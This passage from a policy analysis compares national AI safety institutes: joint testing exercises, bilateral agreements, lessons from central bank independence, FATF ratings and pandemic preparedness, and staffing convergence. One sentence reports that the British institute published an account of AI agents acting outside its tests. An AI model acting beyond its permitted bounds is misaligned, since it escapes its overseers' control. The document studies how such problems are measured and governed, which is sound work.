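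But Singapore's influence is over methods. Leading the language exercise is not evidence that it could get access to an unreleased model, because both models tested were open-weight. Few other countries can copy Singapore's strategy, because a joint exercise needs only one or two coordinators. Kenya's contribution was smaller but easier to copy. It wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise and graded the answers in Kiswahili, which most other members would have struggled to do.

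### Agreements between pairs of countries

Some members also cooperate in pairs. Britain and Australia signed a memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026. According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two institutes will share information about what frontier models can do, study new risks and work on testing methods. The agreement also allows staff exchanges.

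In October, Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership. The St Kitts Nevis Observer reports that they plan to develop compatible security standards, discuss frontier models regularly, and share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

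The Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October. About 30 people took part, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*, 2026). The Japanese institute presented a project to build safety tests for generative AI in Japan, and the South Korean institute presented its work on attacking models that handle images and sound as well as text. They announced no signed agreement or plan for joint work.

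Nearly all of this cooperation consists of sharing information. An institute that learns about a better test still needs engineers and computers to run it, and none of these arrangements would give South Korea's six evaluators more of either. Staff exchanges would help more because people bring home the skills they learn, but neither British agreement commits anyone to an exchange. Britain and Canada had earlier agreed to share computing power, but the reported priorities for their renewed partnership don't include this.

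Information can still be valuable when an institute has no other way to get it. Canada may be unable to test an unreleased American model, but Britain could confidentially warn it about what the model can do. The public doesn't know how much Britain is allowed to share from tests that developers agreed to in confidence.

So far, the joint exercises have probably built more skill than the agreements. Singapore's engineers found their mistake by going through code with British and American colleagues, and anyone can now use the translated prompts. Japan's institute has since started to test models for itself. 日本時事新聞 reports that the institute measured how well models could write attack code, and that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 points out of 16 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. Japan's new funding is a likelier reason for this testing than anything the institute learned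 from the Network, though the joint exercises may have helped.

### From the same score to the same decision

Shared methods can prevent governments from disagreeing by mistake. Without the joint work on the maths test, officials might have thought that Singapore and the United States had tested models of different ability.

Even small differences can matter, though, once a government attaches consequences to a score. Under a hypothetical rule covering every model that scored above 95% on the maths test, Singapore's first result would have exempted Llama-3.1, but its corrected result would not have. Britain's 94.8% would have exempted the model even after debugging. Governments that want to make similar decisions would need to agree on how to run the test and how to treat scores close to the threshold.

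The institutes would also have to agree on which test results make a model too dangerous. Suppose institutes in Brussels, London and Nairobi all found that a new model could complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks. Whether that is too dangerous depends partly on how well each country's hospitals and banks can defend themselves, and on how much risk its government will accept in return for a useful product. The three governments also have very different powers to act on the result.

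The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 is the closest real example. The two institutes published a single set of results, so they did not disagree about how far the model got through a simulated attack. It is unclear whether either government acted on the results, or whether the two would have wanted the same response.

Shared methods would affect decisions more directly if governments wrote them into their rules. The EU's code of practice already requires signatories to show that their tests are valid and reproducible, as the Network's document points out. If the AI Office treated the document as a guide to what "valid" means, a method that the United States and Singapore helped write would affect what companies have to do in Europe. Britain and Canada's plan for compatible standards could have a similar effect. The Network can't make any of this happen, because each government decides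 what to adopt.

The French institute's post has the most useful suggestion for connecting tests to decisions. It advises evaluators to establish at the start which decision a test is meant to inform and what result would change the next step. If the network's members published their answers before a joint exercise, readers could tell whether members disagree about models or about how much risk to accept. The July document tells evaluators to state why they are testing but doesn't ask governments to say what they would do with the result.

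## Older cases in which countries adopted the same institution

The oldest AI safety institutes are three years old, so no one can measure their long-run results yet. Many governments adopted a common design in the older fields of central banking, money laundering control and pandemic preparedness, and researchers have had time to compare the results. Their findings are mixed, but in central banking and pandemic preparedness, some later studies with better data were more favourable to the shared design than the early ones.

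### Central bank independence in law and in practice

An independent central bank can set interest rates and refuse to lend to the government without asking ministers. Economists recommended independence because politicians are tempted to create a short boom before an election, which raises inflation afterwards. Many governments took the advice. Garriga and Rodriguez (2019), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, count 266 reforms to central banks' legal independence between 1985 and 2012, of which 77% strengthened it.

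A classic test of the idea used data from before most of those reforms. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) examined central bank laws in up to 72 countries, 21 industrial and 51 developing, from 1950 to 1989. They scored each law from 0 to 1 on 16 features, such as the length of the governor's term and who wins a dispute with the government. They combined the scores into one index, giving half the weight to limits on lending to the public sector.

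To measure how independent the banks were in practice, they also counted how often each bank changed its governor, and they sent a questionnaire to monetary policy specialists and got usable answers for 23 countries. The law could be a poor guide to practice. Argentina's governor had a legal term of four years, but by tradition offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and the average governor lasted about a year.

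Central banks in industrial and developing countries had almost the same legal independence in the 1980s, with median scores of 0.33 and 0.34. Cukierman and colleagues compared inflation using the share of its value that money loses in a year, which stops a few countries with extreme inflation from dominating the figures. If prices rise at a rate π, money loses π/(1 + π) of its value, so at 100% inflation it loses half.

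In industrial countries, inflation was lower where the law gave the central bank more independence. The difference between Norway's legal independence score of 0.17 and West Germany's 0.69 corresponded to money losing about three percentage points less of its value each year. In developing countries, inflation had no detectable relationship with legal independence, but it was higher where central bank governors were replaced more often. Cukierman and colleagues estimated that money lost an extra 22 percentage points of its value annually when the governor was replaced every year instead of every five years.

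High inflation can also get a governor fired, so inflation might be causing the turnover. Cukierman and colleagues checked this by comparing each decade with the one before. Frequent changes of governor predicted higher inflation in the next decade, and high inflation predicted more frequent changes of governor. They concluded that inflation and weak independence each contribute to the other.

### Where reform made a difference

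*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) offered a political explanation for such uneven results. Governments usually have a reason for bad policies, such as rewarding their supporters. If nothing constrains politicians, they can ignore a new central bank law. If courts, parliaments and voters already constrain them tightly, inflation is probably low anyway and the law can't reduce it much. Reform should therefore have the most effect where constraints are moderate.

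Zimbabwe illustrates the first situation. It gave its central bank more independence in 1995, after pressure from an International Monetary Fund mission, and later had hyperinflation under Robert Mugabe. Britain illustrates the second, since its inflation was already low before the Bank of England became independent in 1998.

Acemoglu and colleagues tested the argument on data from 52 countries for 1972 to 2005. They left out Africa and the former socialist countries, where reforms were hard to identify or to separate from other changes. They recorded when each country passed a major reform, and sorted the countries by how much their political systems limited the executive. The table shows the estimated long-run change in the share of value that money loses each year. The brackets give the probability of an estimate at least that far from zero if reform had no effect.

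| Constraints on politicians | Countries | Effect, all 52 countries | Effect, only the 40 that reformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 8 | −0.02 (0.70) | −0.10 (0.13) |
| Medium | 25 | −0.13 (0.06) | −0.20 (0.01) |
| Strong | 19 | +0.01 (0.75) | −0.06 (0.17) |

In the middle group, money lost 13 to 20 percentage points less of its value each year after a reform. This group differed consistently from the strongly constrained countries, but its difference from the weakly constrained ones was inconsistent and shrank further when Acemoglu and colleagues measured institutions by the rule of law or the control of corruption. Because the weak group had only eight countries, the study provides stronger evidence that rich democracies have little to gain from reform than that reform can't help autocracies.

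Acemoglu and colleagues also warn against reading the figures as proof of cause and effect. Governments often reformed the central bank as part of a wider campaign against inflation, and in Bolivia, Chile and Greece inflation began to fall before the reform.

Acemoglu and colleagues also found signs of a side effect. After Colombia made its central bank independent in 1991, a president who wanted to buy political support could no longer direct the bank to hand out cheap credit, as a predecessor had done in the 1970s, so he raised public spending instead. They call this the seesaw effect, in which a reform blocks one way of pursuing a political goal and politicians pursue it another way. Across the middle group, government spending tended to rise after reform, although this result was less robust than the fall in inflation.

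### Larger samples and longer periods

Later researchers had many more reforms to study. Garriga and Rodriguez examined 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that a move from low to high legal independence went with inflation about one percentage point lower in autocracies and six points lower in full democracies. This is easier to reconcile with the earlier results because most of the strongly constrained countries in the 2008 study were rich OECD members, which Garriga and Rodriguez excluded. Among developing countries, both studies suggest that a law lowers inflation more where politicians face some constraint.

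*Long Run Inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) covers 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and separates immediate from long-run effects. Moving from the lowest quarter of countries for legal central bank independence to the highest cut long-run annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in advanced economies and 10.3 in developing ones. The statistical method is meant to allow for the possibility that governments reform when they have already decided to fight inflation. A later version reports that the result also holds when comparing changes in reforming countries with changes elsewhere.

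Timing probably explains much of the difference from the 1992 finding. In the 1980s, developing countries passed only five reforms that strengthened independence and seven that weakened it. Between 2010 and 2017, they passed 101 that strengthened it. Cukierman and colleagues could compare countries with different laws, but they had few chances to see what happened after a developing country changed its law.

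The laws moved in the same direction without clearly becoming more alike. Average legal independence rose from 0.49 in the 1980s to 0.69 in 2018–23, but the gap between the lowest and highest scores was 0.65 in both periods. Developing and advanced countries had almost identical averages in the 1980s, but advanced countries were about 0.1 ahead by 2018–23. Because the same reform lowered inflation more in developing countries, it would still tend to bring the two groups' inflation rates closer together.

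*Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, which uses the same number of countries and the same period, finds that larger reforms took ten years to have their full effect on monetary discipline. They worked best in democracies and in countries that had not reversed earlier reforms. A summary with the same title from SUERF, a European forum on money and finance, cites research on 118 central banks in the 2010s. About 10% of them faced political pressure in an average year, including some with high legal independence.

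Turnover of directors at AI safety institutes can be compared with turnover of governors at central banks. Cukierman and colleagues thought a central bank's independence was likely to suffer once it changed governor more often than every four or five years. The American centre had three heads between April and late 2026, but that is a much shorter period than the four decades over which the central bank averages were taken. Changes of director are still a useful measure because outsiders can count them easily, unlike most other signs of political pressure on an institute.

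The central bank studies are also relevant to proposals to make institutes legally independent, such as Lee Jeong-heon's amendment in South Korea. They give some reason to expect a benefit, especially in a democracy. They also give some reason to watch for a seesaw effect, since a ministry that lost control of an institute's hiring could still cut the institute's budget or give the most sensitive tests to another agency.

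The analogy with central banks is weakest on how institutions produce results. A central bank controls interest rates, which directly affect inflation, and statisticians publish the inflation rate every month. Most AI safety institutes have no comparable power over AI harm, and nobody publishes a monthly figure for the harm avoided. The EU AI Office comes closest to having such power because it can order changes to a model. Monetary policy also works mainly on domestic prices, whereas an institute's tests can benefit other countries, so a study comparing AI harm in countries with and without an institute would miss much of the benefit.

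### Money laundering: separate grades for laws and results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets global rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 recommendations, which include checking bank customers' identities and recording who really owns a company. Inspectors grade each country on technical compliance (whether it has the required laws and agencies) and effectiveness (how well its system achieves 11 intended outcomes).

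Countries score much higher on technical compliance than on effectiveness. The *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (FATF, 2022) put satisfactory technical compliance at 76%, up from 36% in 2012. But of the 120 countries that inspectors had assessed for effectiveness, 97% had only low or moderate grades for preventing laundering through banks and other private businesses, and just 10% supervised those businesses effectively. The gap is clearest for company ownership, which matters because criminals often hide money behind anonymous firms. On this measure, 52% of countries had adequate laws, but only 9% were substantially effective.

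More recent figures suggest that the gap has persisted. According to NGM, an Australian website, FATF's annual report for 2024–25 put technical compliance above 75% in all major areas. Family Wealth Report describes a fall from 24% to 22% in one measure of effectiveness in the Basel AML Index, a yearly ranking of countries by their risk of money laundering. These figures come from different reports and measure different things, so subtracting one from the other would not give a precise size for the gap. Kateryna Boguslavska, the ranking's author, told Investment Officer when discussing the 2025 edition that observers see the gap all over the world.

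Part of the gap between countries' grades for laws and for effectiveness comes from how FATF keeps its records. Its 2022 report used updated grades for laws if a country had improved them after its inspection, but took the effectiveness grades from the original inspection. A country that had since fixed both its laws and its policing would therefore appear to have fixed only its laws.

The same problem affects countries that leave FATF's "grey list" of places under increased monitoring. They have to carry out an agreed plan to get off the list, but FATF does not then regrade their effectiveness. *Basel AML Index 2025* (Boguslavska, 2025) compensates by assuming that each of them has reached at least a moderate level on every outcome. That may be too generous in some cases, but the old grades are probably too harsh in others.

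An effectiveness grade records inspectors' judgement of how well a system works, so even an accurate grade would not show how much money criminals launder. It is closer to a measure of an AI safety institute's activity and output than of its outcomes. The Basel index isn't designed to measure the amount of laundering either. So the figure of 9% for company ownership doesn't mean that 91% of countries achieve nothing. There is also no reliable data series for laundering, like the one for inflation, that could show whether two decades of new laws have reduced it.

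The laws have become more similar. The Basel Institute on Governance, which publishes the index, reports that average technical compliance has risen by 12 percentage points since 2013, largely because weaker countries caught up. FATF's figure rose much more, from 36% to 76%, so the two bodies evidently measured compliance differently. Practice still varies a great deal with a country's resources. More than 80% of FATF's own members, which are mostly large economies, had a good grade for understanding and responding to their risks, compared with 19% of countries that belong only to its regional partner bodies.

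FATF has responded by changing its inspections. FATF (2026) says the new round puts more weight on results and that relevant countries will get a list of required actions with deadlines. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*, last updated in May 2026, still list the two kinds of grade separately.

Assessments of AI safety institutes could use the same division. The EU AI Office would score very well on legal powers and much less well on practice, and the British institute would score roughly the opposite. An overall ranking might put the two side by side and hide that the EU AI Office needs engineers while the British institute needs legal backing.

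But FATF can grade countries because they have accepted common rules and agreed to inspections. The Network of AI safety institutes has no binding rules, no inspectors and nothing like FATF's grey list. Being listed brings unwelcome scrutiny, so governments have a strong reason to pass whatever laws FATF asks for. AI safety institutes are under less pressure both to satisfy an outside examiner on paper and to improve.

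### Isomorphic mimicry

FATF complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach to new laws and lose sight of results. Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why governments in poor countries struggle to carry out policies, call the wider problem "isomorphic mimicry" in *Building State Capability* (2017). The term describes organisations that adopt the look of a capable institution without its capability. "Isomorphic" comes from DiMaggio and Powell, who used "isomorphism" for the growing similarity of organisations in a field. "Mimicry" comes from biology, where a harmless snake may be protected from predators because it has the markings of a venomous one.

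Organisations can gain in the same way when the people who fund or judge them cannot easily see results. Suppose a donor offers money to a country that reforms how its officials buy goods. The donor can quickly check that parliament has passed a purchasing law, but might need years to find out whether officials have stopped favouring their friends. If the money arrives once the law passes, the agency in charge has little reason to stop the favouritism. An employee who tries a method that suits local conditions may even get into trouble for departing from best practice. Meyer and Rowan's decoupling is the gap between structure and work, and isomorphic mimicry adds an explanation of why the ability to do the work may never develop.

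Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock also warn of "premature load bearing", in which reformers give an organisation tasks it can't handle because it looks capable. The organisation fails, and the failure can destroy what little capability it had.

Zimbabwe's central bank law fits the theory well, since foreign advisers pressed for it and the government then disregarded it. The theory fits AI safety institutes less well, because foreign donors did not pay for most of them, and Britain, Japan and Germany are rich countries with capable civil services. But outsiders can check that an institute has a name, a website and a seat in the Network much more easily than they can judge its tests.

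Premature load bearing, which means giving an institution more work than it can yet handle, may be the more practical warning. South Korea's institute has few staff and is about to start handling public reports of AI harm in addition to its testing. India gave its institute's future director a national testing role before the institute formally existed.

An institution that looks empty can later become effective, as Japan's did. Its institute could not evaluate models itself in April 2026, two years after it opened, but had tested several by October. Although the institute had little capacity at first, it gave the government somewhere to put money and staff once the prime minister wanted a serious testing body. Similarly, the central bank reforms that took ten years to have their full effect included some that an observer in the third year could easily have mistaken for mimicry.

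### Pandemic preparedness and Covid-19 deaths

International health rules adopted in 2005 oblige nearly every country to be able to detect and respond to outbreaks. The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019 by two American non-profit research groups and the Economist Intelligence Unit, scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on these abilities. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. Within months, both had some of the highest Covid-19 death tolls in the world.

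Early studies found the same pattern more widely. Haider and colleagues (2020) reported that scores on the index did not correlate with how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died. Aitken and colleagues (2020) found that countries rated as better prepared reported a heavier disease burden. Many commentators concluded that the index measured little of value.

The early comparisons had two serious weaknesses. Covid-19 was far more dangerous to old people, and countries with high scores tend to have old populations. These countries also tend to have laboratories and registries that can identify a Covid-19 death, so they reported more deaths partly because they were better at counting them.

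Ledesma and colleagues (2023), writing in *BMJ Global Health*, tried to correct for both. They replaced official Covid-19 deaths with estimates of excess mortality, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. They then divided each country's estimate by the number of people who would have died there if each age group had died at the same rate as in a reference country.

Suppose two countries have 50 million people each. The first has an old population, and 60,000 people die in the pandemic. At the reference country's rates, 100,000 would have died, so its ratio of actual to expected deaths is 0.6. The second has a young population and loses 24,000 people. It would have lost 20,000 at the reference rates, so its ratio is 1.2. The first country had two and a half times as many deaths, but half the ratio once age is taken into account. If officials in the second country had recorded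 only 8,000 of its deaths, the first country's death toll would have looked more than seven times as high in the official figures.

With these corrections and an adjustment for national income, Ledesma and colleagues found that countries with higher index scores had lower mortality. This held for the overall score and for the separate scores for preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks.

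The relationship is uncertain, however, because it depends on which estimates of excess mortality are used. It appeared with estimates from a model by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, but not when Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*. They point out that the latter estimates rely more heavily on reported Covid-19 deaths, which could bring back some of the original bias.

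A large 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* had also adjusted for differences between countries, including age. It found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Higher trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections. The early studies seem to have been wrong to treat preparedness as useless or harmful, but the size of its benefit remains uncertain.

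The counting problem would be at least as bad for AI. An institute with skilled testers and good access finds more flaws, so a raw count of known vulnerabilities could make the best-tested models look the most dangerous. Accident counts would have the same problem. The British institute has published an account of agents acting outside its tests, but an institute that runs no such tests would have none to report. Comparisons would also need to adjust for exposure, as Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for age, because more can go wrong in a country whose banks and hospitals use AI heavily.

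The finding about trust is roughly similar to what happens when officials receive a test result. A preparedness score based on the American centre's technical ability would have been accurate, but it would not have predicted that officials would hold back the DeepSeek-R1 results for months.

The pandemic case is the weakest of the three, though, as evidence about copying one institution. The index combined dozens of abilities across hospitals, laboratories and ministries, so a country could score high without having any particular agency. Covid-19 also struck almost every country within a few months and caused deaths that researchers could estimate afterwards. The closest event in AI so far is the announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026, which many governments faced at once, but there is no country-by-country estimate of harm to compare with how well each had prepared.

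## Whether outcomes can be predicted from these comparisons

Forecasts about AI safety institutes contradict each other. Some writers expect governments that face the same technology to end up governing it in similar ways, while others expect differences in money, law and politics to matter more. These forecasts came early, given that researchers took decades to work out what independent central banks achieve.

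### Reasons to expect convergence

The best argument for convergence starts with the small number of AI developers. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) counts 59 notable AI models from the United States and 35 from China in 2025, with companies producing more than 90% of all notable models. Institutes in London, Tokyo and Brussels therefore study largely the same products, increasingly with the same methods. An early OECD post expressed hope that institutes would foster a scientific consensus on what models can do and how to test them. Institutes also learn from each other directly. South Korea's institute has worked on joint projects with Britain's and Singapore's, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair of International*.

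Hodes, one of the forecasters Schwab and colleagues discuss, expects "convergence through practice", in which companies' voluntary commitments gradually become shared assessments and common standards, then market expectations that work much like regulation. This is more plausible than a forecast that depends on governments accepting binding rules, because it doesn't require a treaty.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* offers some evidence for this view. It compares nine frameworks for governing frontier models: six US state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from Anthropic. Under all nine, developers are expected to write a safety framework, publish at least a version of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. CSIS sees an emerging global baseline, which it attributes to governments and companies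 adjusting to each other.

"Global" is an exaggeration, because seven of the nine frameworks are American (the six state bills and Anthropic's proposal) and none is a law or bill from Asia, Africa or Latin America. Anthropic also wrote its proposal to influence this kind of legislation, so it is not independent evidence of agreement. The frameworks also differ on whether to require outsiders to test a model, which is the question closest to an institute's work. Legislators in California and New York removed that requirement from their final laws, while those in Illinois kept it.

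A country's rules may also affect products sold elsewhere. Iradukunda, cited by Schwab and colleagues, argues that companies that signed the EU code would follow it everywhere, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market is expensive. Christoph replies that a company can sell the same model everywhere and, at little cost, write detailed risk documents only for Europe. But Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may require changing the model. The two therefore nearly agree about the models that matter most to AI safety institutes. If they are right, an EU decision could make a model safer in Kenya without making Kenya's institutions more like the EU's.

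### Reasons to expect divergence

The Network's founding agreement committed its members to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* points out that each government could interpret this commitment in its own way and decide how its institute should work. Wählisch expects politics to make institutes diverge, since a new government can change an institute's priorities, its relations with companies and even which risks it studies.

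Schwab and colleagues found that 11 of their 20 jurisdictions had a body for evaluating AI, but only the EU's could act on its findings. They also cite researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank, who believe meaningful coordination is impossible while private companies hold the data on what models can do and rival states refuse binding commitments. The researchers expect this to change only after a cross-border AI crisis.

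Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues also discuss, thinks that countries without a frontier developer can do little to constrain the companies that build the models. Leicht wants these countries to concentrate on how their own people use AI. An institute that took this advice would probably do different work from Britain's, because it would study how its own country's hospitals, banks and public services use AI.

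*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the Network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal", partly because the United States had withdrawn from joint testing. That April judgment now looks too harsh. In July the members published a guide that relied heavily on American work, and the British and American institutes later tested a Chinese model together. The paper's point about software has held up better. Anyone can download Inspect, the British testing tool, so the ability to run tests can spread to countries whose institutes have no authority to act on the results.

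The evidence for convergence is mostly about methods and written rules, while the evidence for divergence is mostly about resources and powers. Both sides could be right about the institutes and still show very little about outcomes.

### Whether staffing is converging

Unequal capacity is the part of the case for divergence that is easiest to check with numbers. UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff. According to the South Korean parliamentary data, the American centre has 34 people, Japan's institute has 31 and South Korea's has six. The American centre plans to grow to 80 and Japan's institute to 60.

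One common measure of convergence, which Faveri and Bhasin also describe, is a fall in the standard deviation between countries over time. The current figures for the four institutes (100, 34, 31 and 6) have a mean of 42.75 and a population standard deviation of 34.8. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives a coefficient of variation of 0.81, which expresses the spread relative to the institutes' average size.

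| | Now | If announced plans are met | If South Korea also reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| United States | 34 | 80 | 80 |
| Japan | 31 | 60 | 60 |
| South Korea | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| Mean | 42.75 | 61.5 | 65 |
| Standard deviation | 34.8 | 35.0 | 29.6 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Standard deviation of logarithms | 1.01 | 1.13 | 0.62 |

If the announced plans are met, the standard deviation of the institutes' sizes would hardly change, which suggests no convergence, but the coefficient of variation would fall by 30%, which suggests considerable convergence. The two measures differ because the institutes would be much larger on average, so the same absolute spread would be smaller relative to their size.

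Taking the natural logarithm of each figure before calculating the standard deviation gives a third answer. Logarithms measure proportional gaps, so the difference between six and 12 people counts as much as the difference between 50 and 100. On this measure the institutes diverge, because South Korea's institute would go from having about a fifth as many staff as Japan's to a tenth as many.

The standard deviation is useful for asking how many more testers one country has than another. Proportional gaps may matter more for what an institute can do, since going from 6 testers to 12 probably changes its work more than going from 94 to 100.

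The last column of the table shows a hypothetical case in which South Korea hires 14 more testers. All three measures would then show the institutes converging. A conclusion that one government could reverse with so few hires is too fragile to support a general claim about international trends.

The figures are also not fully comparable, because Britain's covers technical staff, South Korea's covers only testers, and the American and Japanese figures appear to cover everyone. The calculation assumes that Britain hires nobody and that South Korea, which has not published a target, stays at six. Even perfect figures would measure only staffing, and predicting results from staffing is harder.

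### Why the institutes are weak evidence about outcomes

There are too few institutes to separate the effects of all their differences. Rating each one only as strong or weak in staff, budget, computing power, legal authority, independence and model access gives 64 possible combinations, and there are only about a dozen institutes. Legal authority is the clearest example, because only the EU AI Office has it among the eleven bodies that Schwab and colleagues studied. The Office also serves a market of 27 countries and depends on the Commission for its most important decisions. If companies treat it differently from the other ten bodies, nobody can tell from this sample whether its legal powers are the reason.

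Schwab and colleagues also had difficulty finding something that predicts how a country governs AI. They scored the weight of 20 jurisdictions in AI governance, using economy, defence, diplomacy and other factors. The scores ranged from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France, but they predicted very little. France ranked first and had no binding rules of its own for general-purpose AI, while Brazil ranked twelfth and had 18 binding provisions. Schwab and colleagues suggest that the lack of a frontier developer, which all 20 share, is a better predictor. That may be true, but their sample can't show it because it includes no jurisdictions that host one for comparison.

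The institutes are also not independent of one another, a difficulty social scientists call Galton's problem. The OECD (2026) names Britain's institute as the model for those in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. Their similarity is weaker evidence that the design suits the problem than it would be if all seven countries had arrived at it on their own, because the other six may have repeated a British mistake.

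Das and Guha faced a similar problem in their study of AI registers. Each of their 16 sources appeared in 15 of the pairs they compared, so one unusual register could affect many comparisons. Their shuffling test allowed for this by not treating the pairs as independent observations. A study of AI safety institutes would need a similar correction, and it would have fewer institutes to compare than Das and Guha had sources.

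Choosing cases by membership of the Network introduces another bias. Governments joined because they already wanted to cooperate on testing, so a study of members is likely to find similar aims. Membership is also a poor guide to which countries have an institute. The Network includes Kenya but not Germany, India or Switzerland, while Schwab and colleagues count evaluation bodies in those three countries but not in Kenya. They include India's and Germany's institutes even though neither was fully set up. A researcher could reach different conclusions about how similar the institutes are depending on which list they use.

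Neither list alone can show whether having an institute affects outcomes, because that requires a comparison with countries that have none. Brazil is one such country, and it has more binding law on general-purpose AI than any other jurisdiction in the sample except the EU.

Researchers also have no agreed outcome to compare. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, while governments were building up their institutes. People used AI more and probably reported more of what went wrong, so the increase does not show that institutes cause incidents. Schwab and colleagues also warn that such databases give an incomplete picture.

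Official reporting cannot yet replace these databases. Schwab and colleagues found that ten of the 20 jurisdictions had no domestic duty to report serious AI incidents. Only three provisions in the collected laws and guidance set both a reporting deadline and a consequence for missing it. The researchers also found that each duty covers only what a single organisation controls, so if one model caused small problems at a hundred companies, no authority would be responsible for seeing the pattern.

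Finally, the institutes have changed too quickly for a comparison at one point in time to show much. In 2026 alone, Japan's institute began testing models, Britain's lost and regained access to new American models, and the EU's gained the power to enforce its rules. Some central bank reforms took a decade to have their full effect, which suggests that a few years can be far too short to judge outcomes.

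### Common exposure

Most countries use models from the same few companies, so they share many of the same risks whatever their own institutes do. Reddie points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that leading American models stay in the United States while companies sell their capabilities worldwide through the cloud. A flaw in one of these models, or a fix for it, can affect users in many countries at once, including countries without an institute. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) that the American and British tests improved the security of some of the world's most widely used AI systems.

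Common exposure is the best reason to expect similar outcomes, but it doesn't depend on countries having similar institutes, so a country with no institute could have the same outcome as Britain. The shared outcome could also be bad if every institute missed the same flaw.

Comparing countries with and without an institute can miss the institute's effect when its work also benefits the other countries. Suppose a flaw in a popular model would cause 100 incidents in each of ten equally sized countries. Norland's institute finds the flaw, and the developer's repair cuts the number to 40 everywhere. The institute has prevented 600 incidents, 540 of them abroad, but a researcher who compares Norland with the other nine countries would see 40 incidents in each and conclude that the institute achieved nothing.

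The American export order of June 2026 against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows both the extent and the limits of common exposure. The order targeted foreign nationals, but as ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains, Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so the order effectively shut out Americans too. It also changed Fable 5 for users everywhere, because the model returned about three weeks later with stronger safeguards that also blocked a few more harmless requests.

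According to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI*, Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only for certain American organisations. Australian security agencies had gained access to a preview version of Mythos two weeks before the order and were still waiting to get it back. Countries may therefore have the same exposure to a public model but very different access to a restricted one that could help them find weaknesses in their own software.

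Exposure also varies with a country's defences, its languages and how much AI its own companies build. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) finds that advanced model development is still concentrated in a few countries, but that more governments want AI of their own. If they develop it, they will depend less on foreign testing and more on their own institutes.

### What can be predicted at each level

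Predictions about stated aims are the safest. A government that founds an institute in the next year or two will very probably promise to study advanced models and cooperate with foreign institutes. It is also likely to stress national security, as Britain and Germany have. A later government may rewrite these aims, as the Trump administration did.

A new institute will probably also have no power over companies. Ten of the eleven bodies that Schwab and colleagues counted had none, and neither does the American centre. The main exception would be if a government gave the testing to an existing regulator. An AI law doesn't necessarily give an institute this power, since South Korea has one and its institute still can't stop a release. The rest of the formal structure is harder to predict, because governments have put institutes in ministries, standards bodies, research organisations and loose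 networks.

An institute's work depends more on its resources than on its founding documents. An institute without its own testers and computers will mostly write guides, hold meetings and support other people's research. If it gets money and strong political backing, it may start testing within a year. This second prediction is less certain than the first because the evidence for it comes mainly from Japan.

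Among outputs, test scores should be similar when two competent institutes run the same test on the same open-weight model and agree on the settings and grading. The Network's maths exercise supports this, because the gap between the institutes' scores shrank after the teams compared their code. To test closed models, institutes also need access from the developer. As long as that access is voluntary, most government tests of unreleased American models will probably come from the United States and Britain, though the EU could change this by using its power to evaluate models.

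Outcomes can be predicted only in narrow circumstances. If an institute finds a flaw in a model that the developer runs on its own servers, and the fix is cheap, users in every country with access to the model are likely to benefit, whether or not their country has a similar institute. Results will probably vary more for domestic models, for languages that few institutes test, and for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. They will probably also vary more when the fix is expensive, because an institute that can only advise has little leverage over a company that stands to lose months of sales.

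There is no good basis yet for ranking countries by how safe their institutes make them. Britain has far more testers than South Korea, but nobody knows whether having more testers has reduced AI accidents in Britain, or by how much.

### Studies that could support stronger predictions

The simplest improvement would be a yearly record of each institute's staff by role, budget, computing power, access agreements and completed tests, with tests done before release listed separately from those done afterwards. Schwab and colleagues suggest repeating their study of laws and guidance after 12 months, which would show whether the rules were changing too. With several years of comparable figures, researchers could at least see whether changes in resources come before changes in the institutes' work.

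Studying individual flaws would provide more cases than comparing institutes, because there are only about a dozen institutes but a single one can report dozens of flaws. An institute could record each flaw's severity, when it told the developer, whether the developer already knew, when the flaw was fixed and whether the fix passed another test. An independent auditor could publish totals without revealing details that attackers could use.

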